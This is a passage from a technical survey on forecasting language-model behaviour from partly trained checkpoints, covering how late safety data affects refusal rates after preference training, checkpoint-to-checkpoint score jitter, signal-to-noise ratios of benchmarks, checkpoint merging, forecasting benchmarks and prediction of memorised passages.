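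They made six copies of a one-billion-parameter model that had been trained on 49 billion tokens. They then trained each copy on 500 million more tokens of one kind: ordinary web text, web text with a different filter, mathematics, synthetic teaching material, writing about norms and values, or safety text. The safety text contained harmful scenarios, unsafe draft replies, and criticisms or revisions of those drafts.

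All six then went through the same supervised fine-tuning on 100,000 example conversations, some of which demonstrated refusals. Afterwards, the web-text branch refused 89.5 percent of harmful requests and the safety-text branch 88.2 percent. They were also within about a point of each other on general ability and on following instructions, so a developer who tested both would have had no reason to expect them to behave differently later.

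Both branches then went through direct preference optimization, which trains the model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other. Most of the 60,000 pairs concerned helpfulness, and as a side effect both branches refused less often. The web-text branch's refusal rate fell 32.2 points to roughly 57 percent, and the safety-text branch's fell 24.0 points to roughly 64 percent.

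The researchers also tested whether the safety text had to come last. They trained two more copies on both the safety text and the differently filtered web text, one in each order. The table shows how many points of refusal each branch lost during preference training, on three sets of harmful requests.

| | Web text only | Safety text only | Safety text, then filtered web | Filtered web, then safety text |
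|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 11.7 | 8.4 | 12.7 | 2.6 |
| BeaverTails | 33.0 | 27.8 | 44.2 | 25.2 |
| XSTest, unsafe requests | 51.9 | 35.7 | 50.7 | 34.8 |
| Average | 32.2 | 24.0 | 35.9 | 20.9 |

The last two branches processed the same text, but the one that ended on safety text kept far more of its refusals than the one that began with it, which showed no benefit. Shuffling the whole training set would rarely produce an order this extreme, so the 15-point gap is not an estimate of the effect of ordinary reshuffling. It does show that order can matter when the material near the end is unusual.

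Each result is an average over three seeds, which varied the fine-tuning, the preference training and the evaluation. The 8.2-point gap between the first two branches had an SD of 0.9 across these seeds. Each kind of text had one pretraining branch, so the SD doesn't include chance variation from the final 500 million tokens. A separate branch that went through the safety text once, instead of more than twice, had a similar drop in refusal, so chance variation between branches is a less likely explanation.

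A second family of models supports the result. Starting from a Pythia checkpoint at about 50 billion tokens, the web-text branch lost 25.3 points during preference training and the safety-text branch lost 10.5. The branches were less closely matched beforehand than in the first family, with the safety-text branch about five points lower, but that branch still finished ten points higher.

The late data preserved a general readiness to refuse, so it would be wrong to conclude that the safety-text branch was simply safer. In the main experiment, that branch also refused more harmless requests and scored 0.9 points lower on general ability. A separate classifier that judged the harmfulness of the models' answers found at most a weak difference.

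The effect depended on the size of the final portion relative to the training before it. At 49 billion tokens, the 500 million extra tokens were about 1 percent of the earlier training, and the safety text preserved 9.1 points of refusal (on a version of the test that still included requests overlapping with the training text). After 504 billion tokens, the same portion was 0.1 percent and the safety text preserved 3.0 points, with an SD of 4.5, so the benefit may have been zero. After 4 trillion tokens, it preserved about half a point. Shrinking the portion at the 49-billion-token checkpoint also weakened the effect, which was still clear with 50 million tokens but almost absent with 5 million.

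A few hundred million unusual tokens at the end of a very long run would therefore probably make little difference to refusals, but developers can add much larger special stages. The Japanese model described at the start had a mid-training stage more than a tenth as long as its pretraining, ten times the proportion that changed refusals here. A developer planning such a stage should train her branches on the data she intends to use and measure refusals only after preference training, because a test after supervised fine-tuning would have missed the whole difference between these two models.

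## Jitter between checkpoints and the signal-to-noise ratio of benchmarks

A developer can measure checkpoint jitter with checkpoints she has already saved, whereas branching a run takes extra training. Jitter limits the accuracy of every forecast of a single run, because the finished model is one checkpoint and its score may lie a point or two above or below even a perfectly predicted trend.

### Why neighbouring checkpoints score differently

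*Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining* (Nishida, Isonuma and Oda, 2025) tracked seven language models with 150 million to 13 billion parameters, trained on about 2.1 trillion tokens of Japanese, English and code. It tested checkpoints about a thousand steps apart on nine kinds of task. Scores fluctuated over short intervals throughout training on every kind except machine translation.

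In the largest model, the SD over the last fifth of training ranged from 0.5 points on mathematics to 2.9 on multiple-choice questions, and was 0.6 for the combined score. These SDs include any steady improvement over that period, so they may overstate the jitter. Larger models were not consistently steadier than smaller ones.

Nishida and colleagues plotted individual questions and found that many answers switched repeatedly between right and wrong, even late in training. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.51 and "no" 0.49, a slight change in the weights can make "no" the more likely answer. The score then changes by a whole question although the model has barely changed.

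Scores jitter more between checkpoints when the test is small. Suppose the model switches between refusing and complying on 30 of the developer's 300 harmful requests from one checkpoint to the next, and each switch is equally likely to go in either direction. If the switches are independent, the change in the refusal rate has an SD of √30/300, or 1.8 percentage points. With 3,000 requests and the same share of switches, the SD is 0.6 percentage points.

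Adding more requests helps much less if the changes are not independent. A few training steps might make the model slightly more cautious, and it would then start refusing many borderline requests at once. Something similar happens on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of openly documented models, explains that the developers dropped BoolQ because models usually swung between favouring the more common answer and the less common one.

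Heineman and colleagues found direct evidence that more questions don't always mean less jitter. Most of the tests they examined became more reliable as they grew to about 1,000 questions, but some improved little after that. A machine-written test with about 33,000 questions had the most jitter of the six they compared, more than a sample of 300 questions from ARC Easy, a school science test.

### Comparing jitter with differences between models

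A jitter of one point is a serious problem if the models under comparison differ by one point, and unimportant if they differ by 20. Heineman and colleagues therefore defined a benchmark's noise, its signal and the ratio of the two:

noise = SD of one model's scores at its last n checkpoints / mean of those scores

signal = (highest score − lowest score among comparable models) / mean score of those models

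signal-to-noise ratio = signal / noise

The noise on ARC Challenge for the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model was the SD of its scores over the last 30 checkpoints, spaced 1,000 steps apart, which was 2.1 percent of the mean score. The signal came from other publicly available models trained with a similar amount of compute, whose highest and lowest scores differed by 19.3 percent of their mean. The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore about 9.2, or 9.4 when calculated from the unrounded figures. If the scores averaged 50 percent, the best and worst models would be nearly 10 points apart and the jitter would be about 1 point.

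The ratio also depends on the models. The table lists it for four sizes of OLMo 2 on ARC Challenge, HellaSwag, BoolQ, MBPP (short programming problems) and Minerva MATH (competition mathematics).

| Benchmark | 1 billion | 7 billion | 13 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 39.8 | 23.9 | 17.8 | 8.2 |
| ARC Challenge | 9.4 | 5.9 | 2.3 | 4.7 |
| BoolQ | 4.9 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 2.7 |
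| Minerva MATH | 2.3 | 9.3 | 7.5 | 10.2 |
| MBPP | 0.9 | 5.1 | 4.5 | 3.6 |

ARC Challenge became less useful for larger models because their scores were closer together, even though the scores jittered a little less. Minerva MATH became more useful because its relative noise fell from 0.25 to 0.04 as the models learned to solve the problems. A refusal test could lose its value in the same way as ARC Challenge if nearly every model refuses nearly everything on it.

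Dividing jitter by the mean score makes different kinds of score comparable, but for rare behaviour the result depends heavily on which outcome the developer counts. Suppose a model refuses 95 percent of harmful requests, with a jitter of 1 point. The same data give a relative noise of about 0.01 if she counts refusals and 0.2 if she counts compliance. The signal-to-noise ratio is less sensitive to this choice because the signal is also divided by a mean.

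The definition of signal also suits someone choosing between models better than someone forecasting one run. A forecaster needs to compare the expected change in the score with its jitter. If she expects refusals to rise by 25 points and the jitter is 2 points, the trend is clear. If she expects a rise of only 3 points, she can't infer much from a few checkpoints, however well the test separates other laboratories' models.

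Some studies use "signal-to-noise ratio" for a different quantity. *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* and *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), a report on Portuguese language models, both divide a mean score by a standard deviation, which leaves out how far apart different models' scores are.

Estimating jitter takes a fair number of checkpoints. If the scores are independent and normally distributed, the SD of five checkpoints' scores falls within 20 percent of the true value only about 42 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for 20 checkpoints. Heineman and colleagues reported a higher figure for 20 checkpoints, above 95 percent on most benchmarks, but they drew those 20 from the same 30 checkpoints whose SD they treated as the true value.

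### Jitter as a guide to variation between runs

Measuring variation between runs takes a lot of compute, so Heineman and colleagues tested whether jitter could serve as a proxy. They trained ten models with one billion parameters that differed in their initial weights, and ten more that differed in data order. They averaged the scores of each run's last 20 checkpoints, then calculated the SD of these averages across runs. They also measured jitter over each whole run, as the average size of the change between consecutive checkpoints after subtracting the overall improvement.

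The R² values mentioned earlier, 0.82 for initial weights and 0.86 for data order, come from comparing jitter at the end of a run with variation between runs. Comparing end-of-run jitter with jitter over the whole run gave an R² of 0.95, which is less surprising because both describe movement between checkpoints.

Two quantities can differ in size and still have a high R². If the SD between runs were exactly three times the jitter on every benchmark, R² would be 1, but a developer who used jitter to estimate that SD would be wrong by a factor of three. Jitter also differs widely between benchmarks. In the smallest OLMo 2 model, relative jitter was 0.004 on PIQA and 0.25 on MBPP. With differences this large, the noisiest benchmarks largely determine R², and a quiet benchmark could vary between runs by several times the predicted amount without lowering R² much.

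Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) measured variation between runs directly in *DataDecide*. They trained models of 14 sizes on 25 collections of text, with three seeds each, though only the largest models, with one billion parameters, completed all three runs. On most tests, the standard deviation between these runs was as high as 2 points for some collections.

That figure is the largest of 25 estimates, each of them very rough because it comes from only three runs. Even if all 25 collections had the same true SD, the largest estimate would typically be almost twice that value. A typical SD on these tests could therefore be nearer 1 point, which is still considerable for a developer trying to predict another run. She could not have worked it out from jitter alone.

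With a few complete runs of a smaller model, she could calculate the ratio between the two SDs on her own refusal test.

### What a high ratio predicts

If two models' true scores differ by d and each measured score has a jitter of s, the chance of ranking them wrongly is

Φ(−d / (s√2))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. With a true difference of 1 point and a jitter of 1 point, the worse model comes out ahead 24 percent of the time. With a difference of 3 points, this happens less than 2 percent of the time.

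Heineman and colleagues used the models from *DataDecide* to check whether the ratio predicts ranking errors. For each benchmark, they ranked the 25 text collections by the scores of small models, then counted how many of the 300 pairs had the same order among the largest models. The share of matching pairs is the decision accuracy, which would be about 50 percent by guessing. Across benchmarks, decision accuracy had a correlation of 0.791 with the signal-to-noise ratio, so the ratio accounted for about 63 percent of the variation in decision accuracy. Signal or noise alone predicted it poorly.

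They then tried to predict the exact scores of a model with 13 billion parameters by extending a curve fitted to smaller models. Prediction errors were larger on benchmarks where the large model had more jitter, with a correlation of 0.653. Some of this correlation may be an artefact, because both quantities are relative, and dividing by a low score makes both look large.

Heineman and colleagues still offer a useful warning that a forecast's error can be smaller than the jitter of the model it predicts only by luck. If the developer's refusal rate has a jitter of 2 points and her forecast lands within half a point of the final score, she shouldn't conclude that her method is accurate to half a point.

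### Averaging scores and dropping noisy tests

The simplest remedy is to average the scores of several neighbouring checkpoints. When Heineman and colleagues did this for the last five checkpoints of both the small and the large models, decision accuracy on a 30-test average rose from 68.9 to 71.3 percent. Most changes on individual tests were under a point, and a few were negative. In the curve-fitting experiment, averaging the small models' scores reduced the error on 20 of the 30 tests. On GSM8K, the school mathematics test, the error fell from 7.5 to 3.9 points.

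How much averaging helps depends on how closely successive scores move together. If each of N scores has variance σ² and the average correlation between them is ρ, the variance of their mean is

(σ²/N) × [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

If jitter has a standard deviation (SD) of 2 points, averaging five independent scores reduces the SD to 0.9 points. If the scores have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, averaging reduces it only to 1.5 points.

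Averaging also makes the curve lag behind the model. The imagined developer expects her model's refusal rate to rise from 60 to 85 percent over the remaining 50 checkpoints, or half a point per checkpoint. The average of her latest five scores estimates the rate two checkpoints earlier, so it is about 1 point too low.

A forecaster should fit the trend line to the original scores rather than to five-score moving averages, because fitting a line already averages out jitter. Neighbouring averages share four scores, so their jitter has a correlation of 0.8 even if the jitter in the original scores is independent. If the forecaster fits a line to the averages and uses the standard formula for uncertainty, which assumes independent errors, the small residuals will make the forecast look much more certain than it is.

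Another remedy is to drop the noisiest parts of a test. Heineman and colleagues found that 16 of MMLU's 57 subjects, selected for their high signal-to-noise ratios, had a higher overall ratio than the full test and raised decision accuracy by 2.6 points. On the large machine-written test, using only six topics raised decision accuracy by 5 points.

They suspected that low signal-to-noise ratios indicate poor questions. Earlier researchers had found 20 MMLU subjects in which at least 5 percent of the questions contained errors, and 10 of these were among the 20 subjects with the lowest ratios. But about 7 would be expected there by chance, and 10 or more would occur by chance about once in 13 tries, so this is only weak evidence.

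### Scoring the probability of an answer

Continuous scores, which made progress look steadier on some tests in the repeated runs described earlier, can also improve the signal-to-noise ratio. Heineman and colleagues used one called bits per byte:

bits per byte = −log₂(probability of the correct answer) / length of the answer in bytes

A byte stores one ordinary English letter, so a ten-letter answer takes 10 bytes. If a model gives that answer a probability of 1/1,024, or 1/2^10, the score is 10 bits divided by 10 bytes, or 1 bit per byte. If the probability rises to 1/32, or 1/2^5, the score falls to 0.5, so lower is better. The model might fail to produce the answer in both cases, but the score still reflects the improvement.

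The table compares the usual scores with bits per byte. The signal-to-noise ratios come from models with one billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. Decision accuracy measures how well results from models with 150 million parameters predict the ranking of these larger models.

| Benchmark | Ratio, usual score | Ratio, bits per byte | Decision accuracy, usual score | Decision accuracy, bits per byte |
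|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1.2 | 7.0 | 46.0% | 76.7% |
| MBPP | 2.0 | 41.8 | 68.3% | 95.3% |
| ARC Challenge | 6.6 | 44.8 | 83.3% | 95.0% |
| BoolQ | 1.5 | 64.8 | 47.7% | 62.3% |
| CommonsenseQA | 5.5 | 41.9 | 68.7% | 65.7% |

The largest gains came on tests that were too hard for the small models, where the usual score measured almost nothing. Decision accuracy improved on 90 percent of the benchmarks. On BoolQ and CommonsenseQA, the signal-to-noise ratio rose enormously but decision accuracy remained modest, so a high ratio does not guarantee high decision accuracy.

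These figures use the same score for the small and the large models, so the bits-per-byte columns show only that a small model's bits per byte predict a large model's. A developer usually wants to predict whether the large model will get the answer right, which those columns don't test.

Magnusson and colleagues tested that harder prediction with a closely related score, the probability of the correct answer. On two programming tests, small models' probabilities correctly predicted about 80 percent of the time which large models would solve more problems. On two mathematics tests, the predictions were little better than guessing. Decision accuracy on the mathematics tests exceeded 80 percent only when the researchers also scored the large models by probability.

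The results also changed with scale. Probabilities were most helpful when the small models were far from the target. As the models approached the target's compute budget, ordinary accuracy and continuous scores that account for the wrong options tended to become better predictors. A model can raise the probability of a correct answer while raising that of a wrong answer even more, and the probability of the correct answer alone doesn't reveal this.

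### Averaging the weights themselves

A developer can also average the weights of several checkpoints, rather than their scores, and test the resulting model. This is called checkpoint merging. *MaP* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) combines it with Pass@16, which counts a question as solved if at least one of 16 sampled answers is right. (This is a different Wang from the one who wrote about evaluation noise.)

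The measure of steadiness is the Kendall rank correlation between a checkpoint's position in training and its score (called monotonicity earlier). The table shows averages over two mathematics and two programming tests for models with 1, 4 and 8 billion parameters.

| Method | 1 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One checkpoint, one answer | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Five merged checkpoints | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
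| Pass@16 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Both | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.81 |

(For Pass@16 at 1 billion parameters, *MaP* reports an average of 0.562, but the four results it is based on average 0.71.) A rise from 0.64 to 0.80 means that the later checkpoint scores higher in 90 percent of pairs instead of 82 percent.

In a wider comparison, merging four checkpoints raised the correlation on 13 of 14 tests (from 0.24 to 0.75 on one reading test) but lowered it on MMLU from 0.25 to 0.20. Results for single tests are uncertain. For HumanEval in the smallest model, the 95 percent interval was −0.31 to 0.57 with the ordinary method and 0 to 0.89 with both techniques. The gains were similar at all three model sizes, which is stronger evidence than the gain at any one size.

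Wang and colleagues also trained 12 small models with different learning-rate schedules in the last tenth of pretraining, then fine-tuned them all identically. When they ranked the models before fine-tuning by one answer per question, 33 of the 66 pairs changed order afterwards, which is no better than chance. When they ranked them by Pass@16, 15 pairs changed order. This is encouraging for forecasters, but because the pairs all come from the same 12 models, they provide much less evidence than 66 independent comparisons would.

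A merged model usually performs better than the checkpoints that went into it. Nishida and colleagues showed that its score should be close to the checkpoints' average score if the score changes linearly between their weights. But Wang and colleagues found that merged models could beat the best of the checkpoints they combined. This makes sense if the checkpoints' weights surround a peak in the score, because the average of those weights can score higher than any of them.

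The gain resembles what happens when the learning rate falls. Suppose the model starts from weights θ₀ and successive stretches of training add the changes u₁, u₂ and u₃. Averaging the three checkpoints that follow gives

θ₀ + u₁ + ⅔u₂ + ⅓u₃

so later changes count for less, much as they would if the learning rate had been falling. The match is only approximate, because a lower learning rate would also have altered the changes themselves. *WSM* (2025) proposes using merging in place of the final reduction in the learning rate.

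*Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* (ByteDance, 2025) directly compares merging checkpoints with lowering the learning rate. The researchers split a run after 1.4 trillion tokens and trained both branches on another 250 billion, one at a constant learning rate and the other at a falling rate. Merged checkpoints from the constant-rate branch beat both branches at first and later roughly matched the falling-rate branch. Merging checkpoints from the constant-rate stage raised this model's HumanEval score from 31.1 to 36.6 percent and a larger model's from 54.3 to 61.6 percent.

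NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a much longer run of 25 trillion tokens. While the learning rate was constant, scores were noisy and the best merged model beat the latest checkpoint by 2 to 4 points on an average of 12 tests. This gap slightly overstates the benefit of merging, because the developers chose the best of three merged models each time. The gap shrank once the learning rate began to fall and had almost disappeared by the end.

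This suggests, indirectly, that lowering the learning rate removes much of the random movement that merging averages out. If so, jitter from the middle of a run may overstate that of the finished model. That would also explain why merging sometimes achieves little. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) tested 22 merged models from late in training and found none better across the board than the checkpoint already selected.

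Merging could reduce one of the imagined developer's systematic errors, the gap between a checkpoint at a high learning rate and the finished model. But it can't account for a later change in the training data. In its run, NVIDIA began switching to higher-quality text when the learning rate started to fall, so no merge of earlier checkpoints could have included the effects of that text.

### Refusal and deception rates

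All these results concern tests of knowledge and skill, mostly on models without post-training. Nishida and colleagues leave open whether fine-tuned models fluctuate in the same way. The closest to a safety test in these studies is HateBR, which measures how well models recognise hate speech in Brazilian Portuguese. *Tucano 2 Cool* lists it among the most volatile benchmarks across one model's checkpoints, while three tests based on Brazilian examinations were fairly steady. But recognising hate speech differs from refusing to write it, so HateBR is weak evidence of how much refusal rates jitter.

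Averaging scores across checkpoints should also work for refusals, because it requires no assumption about what the test measures. Averaging makes the trend clearer, but the developer will release only one model, so her forecast interval still has to include the jitter of a single checkpoint.

Dropping noisy questions is more dangerous. Refusals may fluctuate most on the kinds of harm where the model's behaviour is least settled, and removing those requests would produce a smooth curve by leaving out the cases that most need watching. *Olmo 3* took a better approach to a noisy programming test that measured something no other test covered, keeping the test but leaving it out of the overall average. A developer could likewise report an unstable category of harm separately from the average.

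Bits per byte is hard to adapt because a refusal has no single correct wording. If the developer records the probability of the sentence "I can't help with that," her score could get worse as the model gets safer, because later in training the model might refuse more often but explain its reasons in different words. Comparing the probabilities of many refusing and complying openings would be better, for the same reason that scores including the wrong options did better in *DataDecide*. She would still need to check at several checkpoints that the comparison tracks the refusal rate in full answers.

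Deception is even harder to measure with a continuous score. A model can mislead by leaving something out, or by stating a falsehood in words nobody anticipated, so the probability of one particular lie may be only weakly related to how often the model deceives people. Until a continuous score has tracked actual deception across several runs, a noisy count of deceptive answers is the safer basis for a forecast.

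Applied to safety, pass@16 measures the chance that a model complies with a harmful request at least once in 16 attempts. If the model complies 5 percent of the time, that chance is 56 percent. This figure matters when an attacker is persistent, but a developer who wants the ordinary refusal rate should average the 16 answers.

The steadiness measure in *MaP* rewards scores that keep rising. That is reasonable for mathematics, which models generally get better at during pretraining. But a refusal rate may really fall partway through training, and a method that hides the fall would score better on this measure.

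Wang and colleagues argue that a merged model reveals the ability underlying a noisy checkpoint. For refusals, a developer can't assume that the merged model is a better version of the checkpoint, since nobody has shown that averaging weights moves refusal rates in the same direction as further training. She could test this on a completed run by merging checkpoints from its midpoint, giving the merged model the usual brief post-training, and comparing its refusal rate with that of the finished model. NVIDIA's developers chose a merged model as the starting point for post-training. If she plans to release a merged model, she should test that exact model first.

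## Tests of forecasts made from partial runs

Measuring noise helps estimate how accurate a forecast could be at best. To learn how accurate forecasts are in practice, researchers have to make them from part of a run and compare them with the finished model. They also need a simple baseline for the forecast to beat, usually persistence, which repeats the last observed value. If a model refuses 60 percent of harmful requests at the midpoint, the persistence forecast is 60 percent at the end.

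Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, used this baseline in a test on 682 real training runs. (This is a different Zhao from the one who studied clusters of seeds.) The forecasters were 11 language models and a range of statistical methods. Each language model saw the first 20 percent of a run, its settings, a description and parts of the training code, then predicted the loss or reward at eight later points. The score was

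skill = 1 − (error of the forecast / error of persistence)

so 0 means no better than repeating the last value and 1 means a perfect forecast.

On smooth loss curves, the best language model had a skill of 0.66 and the best curve-fitting method 0.62, so their errors were a little over a third of the error of persistence. On the noisier reward curves from reinforcement learning, their skill fell to 0.43 and 0.13. A refusal rate measured on 300 requests probably behaves more like a reward than a loss. If the developer's model ends at 85 percent, persistence is off by 25 points, a forecast with a skill of 0.43 by about 14, and one with a skill of 0.13 by about 22.

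Adding related runs to the prompt cut the error on loss curves by 39 percent, but no method reliably identified the runs that would later fail. The benchmark allowed at most two seeds for each setting, so it can't show how well a forecast tracks the differences between seeds.

A forecaster can also replace a noisy score with a smoother one. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) fitted curves to substitute measures chosen because they change predictably during training. For one model with 7 billion parameters, it used pretraining checkpoints up to step 350,000 and extended the curves to about four times the compute. In post-training it extended them to nearly twice the compute, with an average normalised error of 0.038 in predicting the substitutes. The rank correlation between the substitutes and actual accuracy averaged 0.84 across the post-training checkpoints,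 so forecasts of accuracy have a further source of error.

### Training maps

Van der Wal and colleagues were well placed to look for early signs of failure, because two of their ten runs with 410 million parameters had gone wrong. Their method uses the weights and ignores test scores until the last step:

1. Calculate a set of statistics from the weights at every checkpoint, such as their overall size and how widely they vary.
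2. Rescale each statistic across the seeds of one model size, so that it has a mean of 0 and an SD of 1.
3. Fit a hidden Markov model. This assumes that a run moves through a small number of hidden states, and that the statistics at each checkpoint depend on the current state. The researchers used five states.
4. Label every checkpoint with a state. The sequence of labels is the run's training map.
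5. Count how many checkpoints the run spent in each state.
6. Fit a linear regression that relates the five counts to the finished model's average accuracy on four tests.

The healthy runs passed through the five states in order. The two failed runs entered the third state early, long before their accuracy dropped. They never reached the fourth state and later fell back to an earlier one. With the complete maps, van der Wal and colleagues obtained an R² of 0.99.

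That figure is much weaker evidence than it seems. The five counts always add up to the total number of checkpoints, so the regression fits ten scores with four free slopes and an intercept. If the scores were pure noise, R² would still average 4/9, or 0.44. At the four smaller sizes, where no run failed, R² ranged from 0.03 to 0.75, and none of these values is clearly better than chance.

One run also dominates the result. The paper lists what it calls a regression coefficient for each seed, but the ten values sum to zero and have almost exactly the variance that the regression explains, so they are probably the fitted scores. If so, seed 4 finished about 2.8 SDs below average and seed 3 only 0.6 below, and seed 4 alone accounts for about four fifths of the variation. The regression identifies one very bad run but gives little information about differences among the eight healthy ones.

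The states themselves did carry over between model sizes. The researchers labelled the 410-million-parameter checkpoints with hidden Markov models fitted to smaller runs, each time fitting a new regression to the larger models' final scores. R² was 0.96 or 0.97 when the smaller runs had 31, 70 or 160 million parameters, but 0.18 when they had 14 million. A developer without finished large runs couldn't have made these predictions, because the regressions required those runs' final scores.

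The method failed as an early warning. When van der Wal and colleagues used only part of each run, they needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps for a reliable prediction. If the same proportion held for the imagined developer, she would not learn that her run was failing until about step 420,000 of 500,000, too late to save much computing. By then, the current accuracy might predict the final accuracy just as well, and it is much easier to measure.

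### Ranking partly trained models

Forecasting which of two models will score higher at the end of training is easier than forecasting either score. An error that affects both models equally, such as the effect of a high learning rate, cancels out of the comparison.

Heineman and colleagues tested whether averaging scores across checkpoints improves predictions of how models will rank at the end of training. They used the one-billion-parameter models from *DataDecide*, which differ in their training text. At each point in training, they measured the decision accuracy of the current scores against the final order, using both single-checkpoint scores and an exponential moving average, which gives older scores progressively less weight. The moving average predicted the final order better at almost every training step.

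A simple example shows how much a moving average could help. Suppose two models' true scores differ by 1 point throughout training and each measured score has an independent jitter of 1 point. Ranking the models by a single checkpoint from each then matches the final ranking about 64 percent of the time. A moving average that gives the latest score a weight of 0.2 cuts the jitter to a third and raises agreement to about 75 percent. More smoothing could not raise agreement above 76 percent, because the final scores also have jitter and put the wrong model ahead 24 percent of the time.

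Averaging makes scores lag, but this does little harm to a ranking if all the scores rise at similar rates. The test also compared different recipes. Two seeds of one recipe usually differ by less than two recipes do, so the order of the seeds would be harder to predict.

### How far a mid-run checkpoint falls short

The effect of an unfinished learning-rate schedule doesn't cancel when the target is a score. In *EvoLM*, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) measured this effect by training one-billion-parameter models on 20 and 40 billion tokens, each with a complete schedule. They compared these models with checkpoints taken after the same numbers of tokens from a run planned for 160 billion. After testing general ability, they fine-tuned every model once on 100,000 examples and tested it on the two easiest levels of MATH, a set of competition problems. The table shows scores in percent, with either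 one answer or 16 answers (pass@16) per problem.

| | 20 billion, complete run | 20 billion, checkpoint | 40 billion, complete run | 40 billion, checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of six general tests | 46.43 | 46.07 | 49.38 | 49.06 |
| MATH level 1, one answer | 2.75 | 2.52 | 2.97 | 1.37 |
| MATH level 1, pass@16 | 17.85 | 11.44 | 17.96 | 9.38 |
| MATH level 2, one answer | 3.36 | 1.90 | 3.36 | 2.68 |
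| MATH level 2, pass@16 | 15.10 | 12.64 | 14.88 | 8.72 |

The checkpoint scored lower in all ten comparisons. On the general tests the gap was only 0.3 to 0.4 points, not much more than the standard deviation of 0.25 among Yamaguchi and colleagues' three complete runs, so those results alone would be weak evidence. The pass@16 gaps of 2.5 to 8.6 points are stronger evidence. Level 1 has 437 problems, and the largest gap is nearly four standard errors in an unpaired comparison. The single-answer results are much weaker evidence, since scores of 2.97 and 1.37 percent correspond to only 13 and 6 correct answers.

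Qi and colleagues attribute the shortfall mainly to the learning rate. They trained only one model for each condition, so the shortfall also includes chance differences between runs and fine-tunings. They did not study safety training.

Their result still matters for the refusal forecast because the shortfall was small before fine-tuning and often large afterwards. The imagined developer therefore can't estimate the shortfall from general tests of the pretrained model and would have to measure it on refusals after post-training.

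### Which passages a model will memorise

Language models can repeat passages from their training data word for word, including personal information. In *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023) asked whether a developer could predict which passages a finished model would repeat. They believed they were the first to forecast a fully trained model's behaviour from its own partly trained versions.

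*Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* gave Pythia models the first 32 tokens of a training sequence and counted the sequence as memorised if the model produced the next 32 exactly. The forecast assumed persistence for each sequence, meaning that the finished model would repeat whatever a checkpoint could repeat. The test used only the first 23 million sequences, all of which the earliest checkpoint tested had already processed.

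Precision is the share of predicted sequences that the finished model memorised. Recall is the share of the finished model's memorised sequences that the forecast predicted. Recall matters more here because a released model may have memorised a sequence that the forecast missed, while a false alarm may waste a trial run that uses little compute.

The table shows forecasts for the 12-billion-parameter model, made from either its own checkpoints or smaller finished models. The cost column uses the researchers' approximation that training compute is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens.

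| Source of the forecast | Share of the full training cost | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own checkpoint | 16% | 91.8% | 50.0% |
| Finished 2.8-billion model | 23% | 90.9% | 65.8% |
| Own checkpoint | 30% | 91.5% | 57.5% |
| Own checkpoint | 58% | 91.1% | 71.1% |
| Finished 6.9-billion model | 58% | 88.4% | 79.5% |
| Own checkpoint | 86% | 94.3% | 91.6% |

If the finished model repeats 1,000 sensitive passages, the checkpoint at 16 percent of training would identify 500 of them and wrongly flag about 45 others. The checkpoint at 58 percent would still miss nearly 300. An earlier draft of the paper reported much higher recall because of an error in the analysis code, and the corrected version describes the results as largely negative.

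For the same compute, a smaller finished model often gave a better forecast than a partial run (see the two rows at 58 percent). With more than about a tenth of the full compute budget, the best choice was the smallest model that could use all the available compute. Between about 1 and 10 percent, model size made little difference. Biderman, Khan and colleagues write in their position paper that intermediate checkpoints predict final memorisation better than smaller finished models do. This is true of late checkpoints only if the compute they require is ignored.

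Cost is the right basis for comparison when a developer is deciding what to train as a trial. A developer already training the large model has paid for its checkpoints anyway, so the smaller model is the extra expense. Neither comparison shows the effect of the random seed, because each model size had one run and all the runs used the same data order.

In *Don't Forget!*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) found earlier signs of memorisation in Pythia by comparing memorised sequences with similar ones that the finished models had not memorised. In the one-billion-parameter model, the average loss on sequences that occur often in the training data diverged from the loss on the comparison sequences by step 256. For rare sequences, it diverged by step 1,000, less than 1 percent of the way through training. By step 10,000, the model's most likely token was correct more than 80 percent of the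 time on memorised sequences. A test that requires 32 correct tokens in a row detects memorisation much later, for the same reason that whole-sum accuracy lagged behind progress on single digits.

They then trained a simple classifier to predict which sequences a model would memorise. Its inputs included how closely the weight change from training on a sequence matched the change that would reduce the loss on that sequence. With these inputs, the classifier predicted memorisation better than the loss alone did, especially early in training and in larger models.

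This is not yet a usable forecast. Eichin and colleagues trained the classifier on sequences when they already knew which ones the finished model had memorised, and they tested it on other sequences from the same run. A developer in the middle of a run doesn't know which sequences will end up memorised, and would have to use a classifier trained on an earlier run. Half of the 128 test sequences were also memorised, but the share in real training data is far smaller. If 1 percent of sequences end up memorised and a classifier is right 90 percent of the time on both kinds, only about 8 percent of the sequences it flags will be ones that end up memorised.

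Eichin and colleagues also found noise in the target. Between 10 and 20 percent of the sequences that the 2023 study had recorded as memorised failed the same test on their equipment, usually because a few tokens differed. They suspect that small numerical differences in hardware and software are the cause. A forecast of an all-or-nothing outcome can therefore be marked wrong because of rounding.

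*Predicting memorization within Large Language Models fine-tuned for classification* (2024) predicted memorisation early in fine-tuning, at the first checkpoint where the median training loss had fallen by at least 95 percent. For pretraining, Biderman, Khan and colleagues still list predicting specific memorised sequences as an open problem.

### Forecasts scored seed by seed

The best evidence that a forecast can track differences between seeds comes from tiny models and one simple ability. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe trained 30 two-layer networks on an artificial language, with identical settings except for the seed. The forecasts were of the step at which each network learned to continue a repeated sequence, and this step ranged from 5,650 to 7,400.

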